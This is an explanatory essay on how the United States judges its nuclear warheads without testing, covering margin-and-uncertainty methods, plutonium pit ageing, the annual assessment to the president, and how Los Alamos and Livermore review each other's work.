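The nuclear explosion in a warhead starts in its plutonium core, called the pit. Almost all the pits in today's American warheads date from 1978 to 1989, according to the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel in their foreword to Spaulding's *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025). Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. During the Cold War, a laboratory worried about an old warhead could explode one in Nevada. Los Alamos and Livermore now have to judge every year, without a nuclear test, whether pits as much as 48 years old would still work.

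### What replaced the test

The Department of Energy set up stockpile stewardship in 1993, on instructions from the president and Congress. None of its methods shows everything a nuclear test used to show.

Each year, staff pick weapons at random from the active stockpile, take them apart and inspect them. They test some parts in laboratories and fly mock weapons under realistic conditions. This work has sometimes fallen behind schedule, partly because of limits at the Pantex plant in Texas, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007).

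If inspectors find something that might affect safety or performance, the responsible laboratory opens a significant finding investigation. Its scientists work out the cause, how many weapons share the problem and how much it matters. Shalles (2020) explained for Los Alamos, in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, that the cause may be a manufacturing defect, ageing or the design itself. Inspection is probably much better at finding the first two. Unlike a corroded part, a part that faithfully follows a mistaken design does not look wrong when somebody takes the weapon apart.

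Experiments reproduce parts of the explosion. In a hydrodynamic experiment, scientists put a substitute for plutonium under so much pressure that it flows like a liquid. Subcritical experiments, which the moratorium allows, use real plutonium and chemical explosive. Lasers and other large machines create some of the extreme temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories also study ageing by comparing old plutonium with new and by ageing some samples artificially.

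Computer codes simulate the explosion as a whole, and scientists check the codes against records of old nuclear tests. Some of the physics is still poorly understood, so the codes contain four adjustable settings, known as knobs, which users can turn until the output matches the old data. In *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, thought these four knobs marked the largest gap in what scientists know about nuclear explosions. A code tuned to fit a test will naturally match it, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, and there are no new tests on which to try the code.

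### Margin and uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began to develop a common method for judging warheads from this evidence, which they called the quantification of margins and uncertainties. GAO reported in 2006 that NNSA had since endorsed it as its principal method. It extends the old engineering idea of comparing the load a structure can carry with the heaviest load it is likely to meet.

A nuclear explosion has to pass through several stages, and at each one some quantity must reach a minimum value. The National Research Council called such a requirement a performance gate. For each gate, scientists estimate the value V that the warhead will reach at the low end of its normal range, and the minimum value T that it needs. The margin is the distance between the two:

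M = V − T

Either estimate may be wrong. The true value may fall below V by as much as U₁, and the true minimum may lie above T by as much as U₂. The uncertainty is the sum of these possible errors:

U = U₁ + U₂

If both errors go the wrong way at once, the warhead still passes as long as V − U₁ is greater than T + U₂, or equivalently, M is greater than U. But U is itself an estimate, so the laboratories want the ratio M/U to be well above 1.

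Suppose that two laboratories assess the same gate for the same warhead. The numbers here are invented and have no units.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Value the warhead reaches (V) | 30 | 28 |
| Minimum it needs (T) | 20 | 21 |
| Margin (M) | 10 | 7 |
| Uncertainty (U) | 4 | 5 |
| Ratio (M/U) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Room left in the worst case (M − U) | 6 | 2 |

Both laboratories would pass the warhead, but B's figures leave much less room for error. The table also shows their scientists where to look, since two of the three units of difference in the margin come from V and one comes from T. Perhaps B's code treats a material differently, or A trusts an old test that B considers unreliable. A laboratory working alone would have had no reason to investigate.

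The gap could also come from different definitions of U. The National Research Council found that the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If A's figure of 4 is one standard deviation and B's figure of 5 is two, then A's uncertainty by B's definition is 8. A's ratio falls to 1.25, and A now has more reason to worry than B.

Now suppose both laboratories had found a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4. Their agreement would make it less likely that one of them had a bug in its code or had misread its data, but it would not prove that the true margin was 10. If both codes left out the same physical process, and that process would have reduced the margin by 12, the true margin would be −2. The warhead would fail even though both laboratories had approved it with a calculated margin 2.5 times the uncertainty. This could happen because both laboratories tune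 their codes to records of the same old tests.

A single ratio also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty it contains. The National Research Council illustrated this with two imaginary weapons, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. Loose manufacturing makes one in ten copies of the first weapon a dud, so a commander who uses two has a 99 per cent chance that at least one will work. The second weapon is always built to the same standard, but scientists are only 90 per cent sure of the physics it depends on. Using two doesn't help, since either all of them work or none do. A mistake about a warhead's design is of the second kind, so it could disable every warhead of that type.

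### What reviewers criticised

The National Research Council committee called the method "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more, but also found many problems with it.

One problem was that the method covered little of each warhead. In the annual assessment for 2007, the laboratories explicitly applied it to only one performance measure per warhead, which they assumed was the most important. They had not yet applied it to safety or security. The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that a Sandia representative told the committee the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized" that summer, using the method's initials. Those figures are almost twenty years old, and the laboratories were already extending the method at the time.

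The committee's objections to how the laboratories calculated U are more serious, because they would apply even if every gate had a ratio. The laboratories mostly varied a code's inputs and watched how much the results changed, which shows how sensitive the code is but not how far it is from reality. If the code omits a physical process, a U calculated this way doesn't include the resulting error, however important the process is. The committee also considered it circular to use the codes to decide which parts of them needed improvement.

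Scientists can also mistake one kind of error for another. If a simulation is too coarse, its results may differ from an experiment in a way that looks like faulty physics, and scientists may spend years correcting the wrong thing. They can measure a model's error only by comparing it with experiments, but a good match in one case does not show how accurate the model will be in an untested one. The laboratories have to rely on experienced designers to judge whether a new problem is close enough to the old tests. The committee expected the number of such designers to shrink unless the laboratories worked to keep and train them.

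The method's defenders reasonably reply that most of these problems would arise with any way of judging a warhead without a test, as the National Academies acknowledged in the introduction to the same review. Before the 2007 assessment, the laboratories had estimated their uncertainties mainly by expert judgement. A designer who writes down a value for U at least gives critics a specific number to challenge. Los Alamos also used the method to close an investigation that had been open for nine years, and to choose two design changes that it expected to increase one warhead's margin.

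The committee strongly favoured having the laboratories review one another's assessments, because they would bring different codes, methods and philosophies to the same warhead. It thought outside bodies could usefully examine the laboratories' approach but could not do the analysis themselves.

The committee considered the ratio most useful for tracking how one warhead changes over time. An unknown error in the code may distort this year's ratio and last year's by similar amounts, so a fall in the ratio can still indicate a real change in the warhead. The study of ageing plutonium depends on such comparisons.

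### How long does plutonium last?

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the age at which ageing has removed an unacceptable amount of the weapon's margin. The lifetime therefore depends on the weapon as well as the plutonium. Suppose that ageing reduces the margin of the warhead in the earlier example by one unit every 20 years, and that U stays the same. Laboratory A would expect M to fall to U after 120 years and laboratory B after only 40, even if they agreed completely about how the plutonium ages.

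In 2006, after five years of work, the two laboratories completed their first big study of how long pits last. They estimated that most would last at least 85 years, according to a government statement quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2006). For the oldest pits, which date from the late 1970s, that means until the 2060s. The JASON panel reviewed the study and put the minimum lifetime of most pit types at 100 years. The other types had shorter estimated lifetimes, but the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already carrying them out.

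JASON judged the laboratories' framework scientifically valid, but it was reviewing work the laboratories had done with their own experiments, simulations and old test data, so its higher figure does not independently confirm their result. NNSA also pointed out that plutonium was only one possible source of failure. Chemical explosives also age, metal parts corrode, and inspectors may find other defects.

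The work then slowed. JASON returned to the subject in 2019 but gave no new estimates of pit lifetimes. An NNSA official blamed a lack of data, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*. In its letter to NNSA, *pit aging* (2019), JASON complained that ageing studies "have not been sufficiently prioritized over the past decade". It saw no impending problem in the stockpile but urged the government to resume making pits as a precaution, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020).

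Before 2010, tests of plutonium as old as that in the stockpile had shown no deterioration that mattered to a weapon's performance, partly because the metal repairs some of its own radiation damage, a process called annealing. After 2010, scientists began to see some effects of ageing in both stockpile-age plutonium and artificially aged samples. NNSA responded in 2021 with a ten-year research plan.

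In March 2026 JASON reviewed the first five years of that plan. It found that the properties of plutonium were changing gradually and that the stockpile's plutonium appeared "to be aging slowly". It concluded that the deterioration seen so far did not cast doubt on the weapons' current performance.

This is reassuring about the present, but JASON was cautious about extending it to the future. Its public summary gives no new estimate of pit lifetime in years. The laboratories are due to deliver updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon, as a function of pit age, by fiscal 2030. An important new facility for subcritical experiments is late, and JASON wanted NNSA to be using it before 2030 if possible and by fiscal 2035 at the latest. The panel also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when the data had been collected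 for another purpose. It wanted rigorous external review of such work before officials based important decisions on it.

In July 2026 the government publicly released the summary with both pages of findings blanked out, leaving little more than JASON's cover page legible. It released a readable version in August but withheld the full report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*.

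The findings matter to a dispute over whether the country needs to make new pits on a large scale, which would be costly. Garwin and von Hippel, who doubted that it did, wrote in 2025 that inspectors had found the plutonium in old pits to be "pristine". JASON's summary, by contrast, describes real changes in the metal, but it gives little support to the fear that today's pits are failing. The panel again recommended a capacity to make new pits, in case later results are worse.

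### The yearly report to the president

The results of this work go to the president once a year. The practice began on 11 August 1995, when President Clinton announced his support for a complete ban on nuclear tests. To reassure people who did not trust untested weapons, he ordered an "annual reporting and certification requirement". He also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the test ban treaty if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told him they could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent.

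The yearly report continued after the Senate rejected the treaty, and Congress wrote it into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2003. In December 2025 Congress moved the provision to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, as section 6117, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*.

The whole cycle takes about 14 months. At Los Alamos, it starts in January with instructions from NNSA. Los Alamos and Sandia staff then write a technical report on each warhead type they are responsible for, and colleagues, the other laboratories, NNSA and the military comment on successive drafts. The final versions are ready in late July. Shalles noted that nobody runs new calculations or experiments just for these reports. The reports summarise ongoing work, so an error in that work can pass into them unless a reviewer questions it. NNSA has also told the laboratories not to use the reports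 to campaign for new facilities or upgrades, which would benefit the laboratories.

The laboratory's director reads the reports and hears from a red team, experts from the rival design laboratory, and the scientists who look after each warhead. The director then signs a letter, which must state whether any problem requires a nuclear test. The director must also name tests that would be useful but not necessary, and judge how ready the country is to carry them out. The law allows until 1 December for the letter, but the Los Alamos director signs it by the end of September.

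The head of U.S. Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, judges the warheads separately. The commander relies largely on a team of advisers, most of them retired from the laboratories, the armed services or defence companies. They meet for about a week each June to hear from everyone involved, then report on each warhead and on any disagreements with the laboratories. They have some independence because they don't work for the laboratory directors. But they get much of their technical evidence from the laboratories' briefings, so they are less likely to find a hidden mistake in a computer code.

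The Secretaries of Defense and Energy send all the letters, along with their own conclusions, to the president by 1 February. The president must pass them to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that deadline, the laboratory directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March.

A 14-month process would be too slow for reporting an urgent problem. Officials told GAO that they would inform the president at once if a warhead developed a problem that only a nuclear test could resolve. Before recommending a test, they would consider replacing a part, refurbishing the warhead or retiring some of the weapons. They might also grant the warhead an exception to one of its requirements, which would lower the standard without changing the weapon.

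### Why it is not a yearly certification

People often call this process annual certification. Clinton used the word in 1995, and JASON still wrote of "annual certification" in 2026. The laboratories use the term only for a director's finding that a warhead type meets the military's requirements, can survive the conditions on the way to its target, and is compatible with its missile or aircraft. That certification lasts until the laboratory withdraws it or the military retires the weapon.

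In the annual assessment, the director judges whether the warhead still meets the standard to which it was certified. The assessment therefore focuses on what has changed, such as the age of the plutonium. It is less suited to finding a mistake that was in the design from the start and that the original tests did not reveal. A scientist with a better code might still notice such a mistake, but no change in the weapon would prompt the search.

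An annual certification would presumably lapse if a director who had doubts refused to sign it. Under the actual system, the warhead stays certified by default, and a director who has doubts must state them in the letter.

Congress has therefore tried to ensure that such a letter would arrive unaltered. The two Secretaries must forward each report "without change", though they may add comments. Another section of the U.S. Code, *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, forbids anyone to punish or restrain a director for giving professional views on the stockpile to the president, the National Security Council or Congress.

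These rules protect a director's opinion from the officials above, but they don't ensure that it is correct. The reports are also classified, so the public rarely learns what the directors disagree about. According to GAO, officials noted in the package for 2005 that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate. The laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command also disagreed about the long-term need for nuclear tests.

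## How does one laboratory check the other's warheads?

In 1996 a team from Livermore began to re-examine the W76, a warhead that Los Alamos had designed for the Navy's Trident missiles. Neither laboratory had reviewed the other's work so intensively since nuclear testing stopped. The laboratories have since tried several other ways of checking each other's warheads. These differ in what the reviewers may see, whether they can do their own calculations, and who is told what they find.

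### Two teams on one warhead

The government called the W76 exercise dual revalidation. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico site, which had designed the warhead, and the other came from Livermore and Sandia's California site. Each team separately studied the design, test history and inspection records, and judged whether the W76 still met the military's requirements. A joint group of military and civilian officials coordinated the work. The National Academies committee noted that the teams were not completely separate, because Sandia drew its component specialists mainly from the New Mexico site.

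Livermore's team ran its own experiments and calculations. In *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Budget Request for FY 2002*, Tarter (2001), Livermore's director, told a Senate committee that the team had carried out the first hydrodynamic test of its kind on the W76. It had also run many engineering tests and recalculated the warhead's margins with the newest codes. Tarter was asking for money, but the government did use the results to plan the W76's refurbishment.

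The review was slow. The National Academies committee dated it to 1996 and 1997, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Stockpile Stewardship Program 30-Day Review* (1999) listed it as complete in November 1999, and the California team submitted its final report only in March 2000. The stockpile then contained nine classes of weapon. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *FY 1999 Report* that, at three and a half years for each class, a full round would take more than 30 years. The review also took up the time of experienced weapon designers, who were scarce and had other urgent work.

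Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, served on a panel that Congress had created to judge whether the country could stay confident in its warheads without testing. Its chairman was John Foster, a former director of Livermore. The panel wanted to keep dual revalidation but make it faster. The Energy Department wanted to replace it with baselining, in which one laboratory builds a computer model of a warhead and checks that the model reproduces the warhead's test history. The department argued that baselining and the yearly assessment together would amount to practically the same thing as dual revalidation.

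Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2001) disagreed in *FY 2000 Report to Congress*. They thought a review by a competing laboratory was likely to be more effective, and wrote that such a review "is, and should be, inherently adversarial". They also noted that the official reliability reports had always counted a warhead's nuclear components as 100 per cent reliable. The reliability figure therefore did not show how much doubt there was about those components.

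The panel had the better argument on this point, because a laboratory that baselines its own warhead may well find gaps in its records and mistakes in its old calculations but is much less likely to question an assumption that all its designers share. The department's complaint about time was also fair, and the panel accepted it. The government did not repeat dual revalidation, and the laboratories moved to smaller, less formal reviews that they found less cumbersome.

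### A Los Alamos warhead moves to Livermore

In January 2001 NNSA put Livermore in charge of refurbishing and certifying the nuclear components of the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. NNSA made the change to balance the laboratories' workloads, not because it doubted the design, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Refurbishment of the W80* (2003). Los Alamos, which had started the refurbishment in 1998, became the reviewer.

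Livermore's work on the W80 was the first time the government had asked one laboratory to take over the continuing evaluation of the other's warhead. Livermore had to build a model that could reproduce the W80's test history, and its scientists had to go through the whole design because they might need to change or remake parts of it. The National Academies committee said the project had aspects of both a peer review and a design competition but was neither.

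The New Mexico and California laboratories had developed a modern baseline for the W80 together, for a government study in 2000, and Tarter told the Senate that Livermore's work built on it. This probably saved a lot of time, but a mistake in the joint baseline could have passed into Livermore's model. The W76 teams ran less of this risk because they had worked separately.

On the other hand, Livermore had a stronger reason to look for flaws than an ordinary reviewer, who may be embarrassed by missing one. A laboratory that takes over a warhead has to vouch for it every year and deal with any flaw it missed. Los Alamos reviewed Livermore's work several times, and Livermore had taken over responsibility for the warhead by 2005, according to GAO.

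The government has rarely made such transfers. In July 2010 NNSA chose Livermore to lead the refurbishment of the W78, another Los Alamos design, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Life of an Aging Weapon* (2012). But Los Alamos was still responsible for the existing W78 in 2020. The benefit of a transfer also fades with time. Livermore has now worked on the W80 for about 25 years, long enough to develop its own habits and assumptions, and Los Alamos is now the laboratory with an outside view of the weapon.

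Refurbishments also include a form of peer review. Under a process that NNSA formalised in 2004, a review team joins while the designers are comparing options and choosing a provisional design, and it includes experts from the other design laboratory as needed. The reviewers and designers set the review schedule together, which is practical but gives the designers some say in how they are reviewed. Los Alamos is the reviewer for the W80-4, the latest refurbishment of the W80, and also produces its detonator components, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *W80-4 Life Extension Program enters Phase 6.4, production engineering*. Los Alamos therefore has a stake in the project it is reviewing.

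### Red teams

In 2001 a panel that included Agnew suggested that each laboratory hold a "Devil's Advocate" review of every warhead. A team would list all the ways the warhead could fail over the next decade, including failures its members did not expect. The panel was worried about complacency because it had found that when somebody raised a possible failure, people too often looked for reasons not to investigate.

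In its final report (2002), the panel proposed two separate checks. The laboratory in charge of a warhead would form a red team from its own staff and any outsiders it chose, such as retired designers. The rival laboratory would carry out its own peer review, and the results would go to the directors of both laboratories.

Congress soon made red teams compulsory, with members drawn from all three laboratories, which gave them more independence than the panel had asked for. But the law requires a red team to challenge the laboratory's assessments, which is a narrower job than listing every way a warhead could fail. A team that starts from the laboratory's own reports may miss a problem that isn't in them.

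The Los Alamos director formally appoints the red team in February. Its members read drafts of the annual reports, question the people who look after each warhead, attend the director's briefings and deliver a written report in August. GAO found in 2007 that red teams could interview any employee without telling management first. Some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent, presumably because they no longer had careers at the laboratory to protect.

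The red teams were much weaker in other ways. They had no budget and could not run experiments or collect data, so they could only ask questions and make recommendations. A good red team might notice that a conclusion did not follow from the evidence, or hear from a junior scientist whose worry had not reached the director. But if the scientists said that their code gave a certain margin, the red team could not run its own experiment to check.

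By law, a red team reports to the head of the laboratory it is examining. Each director has to summarise and discuss the team's findings in the yearly letter to Washington. In 2007, Los Alamos shared the findings with its director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia also shared them more widely with their staff.

### Independent assessment with separate codes

In 2008 the directors of the two design laboratories and NNSA started the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP), which gave reviewers the means to do their own calculations. For each warhead, the director of the responsible laboratory relies on a team at the other laboratory. That team models the warhead with its own codes and methods, compares its performance with the requirements, and reports directly to that director.

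Los Alamos and Livermore have used different physics models, including different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. A result that depends on a peculiarity of one laboratory's code may therefore not appear in the other's.

Congress gave INWAP a legal basis in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2010. The U.S. Code calls the reviewers "dual validation teams", which are easily confused with the dual revalidation of the W76. They must come from the laboratory that is not in charge of the warhead. They have access to all inspection data and all underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, and must do independent calculations and pursue independent experiments. But the law lets the head of NNSA decide whether to set up these teams, while it requires red teams, which have weaker tools.

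Shalles described the yearly cycle at Los Alamos in 2020. Four Livermore teams assessed the laboratory's four types of weapon: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. They concentrated on nuclear performance, though they could also look at materials, chemistry or engineering. For the W76, a year's cycle would go like this:

- In April the Livermore team gives a preliminary report to the Los Alamos staff who work on the W76.
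- In July it reports to the deputy director in charge of weapons.
- In August it briefs the director, who also takes account of a response from the laboratory's own design team.
- By 30 September the director signs the annual letter.
- In December the Livermore team delivers its written report.

The scientists under review hear the criticism about four months before their director does. This is sensible because the Livermore team may have misread an old test record, and the people who know the W76 best can correct the mistake before it wastes the director's time. But it also gives them four months to prepare a defence, and perhaps to persuade the reviewers to soften their conclusions.

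The written report arrives more than two months after the director has signed, so the director has to decide from the August briefing and whatever came before it. The red team, which by law must also examine the Livermore team's work, submits its own report in August, so it too has to rely on preliminary versions. If the full analysis raised a serious doubt that the briefing had missed, the director would already have sent the letter to Washington, though the written report could still help with the following year's assessment.

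In *Developing the Annual Assessment*, Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, described hearing that summer from the warhead managers, the red team and the Livermore teams before signing the letter "confidently". Wallace did not mention any disagreements, but a director could hardly describe those in a public magazine.

| Form of check | Who does it | What they can see | Their own work | Whom they answer to |
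|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual revalidation (W76) | The rival laboratory, alongside the original designers | Design, test and inspection records | Calculations and experiments | The joint group of officials in charge of the warhead |
| Transfer (W80) | The rival laboratory takes over, and the original designers review its work | Everything about the warhead | All the work needed to refurbish and certify it | NNSA |
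| Red team | Experts from all three laboratories | Draft reports, briefings and staff | No experiments or data collection as of 2007 | The director of the laboratory under review |
| INWAP | The rival laboratory | All inspection and nuclear test data | Calculations with its own codes, and experiments under the law | The director who asked for the review |

### Eight hundred reviews a year

These are only a small part of the laboratories' reviewing. Each of the three laboratories estimated for the National Academies committee that it took part in about 800 reviews of nuclear weapons or weapons science in a typical year, or roughly three every working day. About half were entirely internal. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about a quarter involved people from elsewhere in the weapons programme, and another quarter included people from outside it, such as academics, military customers or British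 weapons scientists.

The figures are rough. Two of the laboratories counted work on foreign weapons and nuclear forensics and the third did not, so the committee refused to compare exact numbers. The total also includes reviews ranging from fairly casual talks with colleagues to carefully managed examinations of high-stakes work. Apart from INWAP, red teams, refurbishments and investigations of defects, the committee heard of no formal written review process at the two design laboratories. Sandia had a more formal system, even though it can test most of its own parts and has no full counterpart to review it.

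The figure of 800 is therefore weak evidence of how well the rivals check each other. An internal review can catch an arithmetic error or a bad choice of material, but hundreds of them may still leave a shared assumption unquestioned, and each one takes time that staff could spend on research. A single INWAP assessment, in which another laboratory models the whole warhead with different tools, is probably as useful for finding mistaken shared assumptions as a great many internal reviews.

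Official accounts also seem to disagree about whether the annual assessment includes peer review. Shalles wrote that the reporting process "does not involve inter-laboratory peer review, per se". The National Academies committee wrote that both the law and NNSA's directives require an independent review as part of the assessment, and it counted red teams as interlaboratory peer review.

Shalles and the committee were describing different things. Shalles meant compiling the annual report on each warhead. Livermore comments on a draft of that report, but nobody re-examines the warhead or the science behind the summary in order to write it. The committee meant the whole assessment, including the director's annual letter. The red team and the Livermore teams re-examine the warhead alongside the reporting process, in time for the director's decision, and Shalles listed their briefings among the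 things that help the director write the letter.

### No winner and no loser

Current and former laboratory directors told the National Academies committee that INWAP worked partly because it had "no winner and no loser". No money depends on the outcome, and the results are for the director's use, so the two teams can discuss a problem without fearing that their laboratory will lose a project. The reviewers also learn about a warhead they may one day have to help repair. Agnew and colleagues had wanted each laboratory to stop thinking that it "owns" the warheads it designed, and INWAP seems to have helped.

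The directors had seen a harsher method tried in the mid-2000s, when each laboratory produced its own design for a proposed new weapon called the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting in front of Pentagon and NNSA officials. Congress then cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype. The meeting had produced substantive improvements to both designs, but the committee found that it had also caused deep resentment at both laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015.

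A private review also has drawbacks. The director of the laboratory under review chooses which issues the other laboratory will examine, so a problem that has never occurred to the director may be left out. The results then go to the director, who has an interest in a reassuring answer. The director must include a concise summary of them in the annual letter, but decides how to summarise the criticism.

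In 2001 the Foster panel recommended sending the results of reviews between the laboratories to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials from the Defense and Energy Departments. The council could then have compared the criticism with the laboratory's reply. But it might also have cut a programme over a preliminary concern that later proved unfounded, and reviewers who expected that might have become more guarded. In 2006 the laboratories tried a milder step, bringing both directors together to hear their staffs' briefings on the annual assessment.

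It is hard to tell from public evidence whether INWAP struck the right balance. The panel never judged INWAP, which began years after the panel finished its work. The National Academies committee did, and concluded that INWAP and similar processes had increased confidence in the stockpile. But much of what the committee heard came from the laboratories themselves, and a review that finds nothing can raise confidence even if the reviewer looked in the wrong place.

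A Livermore team would find it difficult to pursue its concerns about a Los Alamos warhead after the Los Alamos director had heard and rejected them. Livermore's annual letter covers only the warheads Livermore is responsible for. Its director could still warn the president, and the law protects directors who give such advice. But that would mean bypassing a colleague who had asked for the review in confidence, and whose scientists assess Livermore's warheads every year.

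## Which errors did the rival laboratory catch, and which did it miss?

Most disputes between Los Alamos and Livermore stay in classified meetings, but a few have become public, as have some errors that neither laboratory caught in time. The public accounts come from auditors, journalists and the laboratories themselves, and often leave out who first noticed a problem.

### Two descriptions of plutonium

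An equation of state describes how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature. If the one for plutonium is wrong, every simulation that uses it will be somewhat wrong too. Los Alamos and Livermore worked out their equations in fundamentally different ways, and for years they disagreed about the results.

The National Academies committee reported that the two laboratories eventually studied where each approach did and did not fit the experimental data. This settled some of their long-standing differences and made their simulations of the nuclear explosive package less uncertain.

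Without the second laboratory, scientists would have had only one equation and no rival answer to explain. But the disagreement did not correct anything by itself. Both laboratories kept judging warheads while it lasted, and it narrowed only when they made a determined effort to compare their work. The committee did not say that either laboratory had been right. Each approach apparently failed to fit some of the data, so the comparison probably improved both.

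### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s Livermore scientists were trying to build a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that would fire X-rays at Soviet missiles. The project became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The National Academies committee called it a "famous case" and wrote, in a single sentence, that Los Alamos had shown the concept to be infeasible.

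According to two reports GAO wrote at the time, Livermore's own scientists played a much larger part in catching the mistake than this account suggests. If the account were complete, the case would be the best public example of one laboratory catching the other's mistake.

GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) examined a Los Angeles Times article from November 1985. According to the article, scientists at Los Alamos, at Livermore and in the JASON group had all identified serious technical problems by the summer of 1985, and the first critique dated from August 1984. The auditors found that Livermore scientists had themselves questioned the accuracy of some test data. The intense laser pulse interacted with the instrument measuring it, so earlier calculations of the beam's power were inaccurate. Livermore briefed missile defence officials on its results in June 1985, then had to brief them again in July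 with revised figures.

The auditors interviewed every critic the newspaper had named. All took part in the programme or peer-reviewed it, and they generally supported it while pointing out problems. None doubted that the device had produced laser light. The August 1984 critique came almost a year before Livermore revised its figures, so criticism from Los Alamos may have prompted the correction, but GAO's public report does not show who saw the problem first.

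People at Livermore also disagreed about what to tell the government. In December 1983 Edward Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, thought this was premature. He drafted a letter in which he called the agreement "qualitative" and said many questions about the physics were still open. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, and Woodruff did not.

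A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a much more powerful version, a single laser "the size of an executive desk", could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. This version was then mainly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another correction, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) recounts that Batzel again preferred him not to send it.

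One of Batzel's reasons was that he thought Keyworth, a physicist, already knew that Teller was an optimist. He also objected to the second letter's request to Nitze for money outside the normal budget process. Batzel suggested that Woodruff make his case to Nitze in person, which Woodruff did for about two hours. But Woodruff left Nitze nothing in writing, and he never got to present his view to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller, or to William Casey, the director of the CIA. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed Casey in April 1985, using test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect.

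Woodruff had himself written in a January 1984 memo that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which makes the story less flattering to him. GAO found that Livermore's official statements resembled many of Teller's, and that the laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's claims were accurate. It did not try to decide who was right. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that GAO refused a congressman's 1989 demand to retract the report, but conceded that some of the scientists might since have changed their minds.

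Los Alamos was a critic, but its staff and Sandia's also helped Livermore prepare a plan in May 1984 that was optimistic about reaching the laser's original brightness goal. Keyworth had led the physics division at Los Alamos before he went to the White House. The Energy Department later asked two people from outside Los Alamos, former Sandia president George Dacey and former Livermore director John Foster, to investigate Woodruff's complaints. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals.

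The United States never built the weapon, and the National Academies committee, whose members held clearances, may have known of classified Los Alamos work that settled the question. On the public evidence, however, Livermore's staff found at least some of the bad data themselves, and the worse failure was that written corrections did not reach the officials who had read Teller's letters. Los Alamos could in principle have warned those officials, because Batzel had no authority over it, but GAO's public reports do not describe any such warning to the White House.

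### Was the W88 unsafe?

A rival can also raise a false alarm. According to Washington Monthly, at the end of the Cold War Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. They concluded, "wrongly as it turned out", that it was unsafe, and advised against building it. Los Alamos took this as an insult.

The magazine does not name a reviewer, cite a document or give a date, so the story is best treated as unconfirmed. The timing is also odd, because the W88 entered the stockpile in 1990, and advice against building it would have come late by then.

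Doubts about the W88's safety are much better documented than the review. In February 1990 the directors of the design laboratories told a congressional hearing that they were concerned about the safety of the American arsenal. A three-person panel under Sidney Drell of Stanford University then studied the issue for the House Armed Services Committee. In *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1991) graded each warhead from A to D according to its safety features. Ray Kidder was a Livermore physicist, but he wrote the report at the request of members of Congress.

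The W88 got a C. It was well protected against an accidental electrical signal, but it did not use the newer, less sensitive explosive. On a Trident missile, up to eight warheads surround a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate. Kidder pointed out that the older W76 warheads had the same problem and were far more numerous. He thought Drell's panel had largely overlooked this.

On the panel's recommendation, officials had crews attach the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube, so a propellant accident during loading could no longer set off the warheads' explosive. In the mid-1990s the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* noted that the government was not planning to replace any warhead for safety reasons. The group argued that new designs would be less reliable because nobody could test them.

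Whether Livermore was wrong depends on what its reviewers said. Kidder's assessment supports them if they said that the W88 lacked an important safety feature, but the government disagreed that the warhead was too dangerous to deploy. The lack of a serious accident since then does not prove the government right, because the risk in dispute was small. One safety standard requires the chance of a significant nuclear explosion to be less than one in a million if a warhead's chemical explosive goes off at a single point, and a few decades without an accident cannot show whether a warhead meets that standard.

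Livermore also had a motive to find fault, since it had competed for the W88 and lost. One of the replacements Kidder suggested was Livermore's W87 warhead. He expected only two types then in service to keep an A, the W87 and the B83 bomb, both from Livermore. But he gave a D to Livermore's warhead for the older Poseidon missile, so he was not simply marking down the rival laboratory's weapons.

### Errors that outsiders caught

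Sandia gave the National Academies committee an example of an error that neither design laboratory caught. Sandia's staff had made a mathematical mistake about a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a warhead, and their in-house reviews had missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the mistake, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem.

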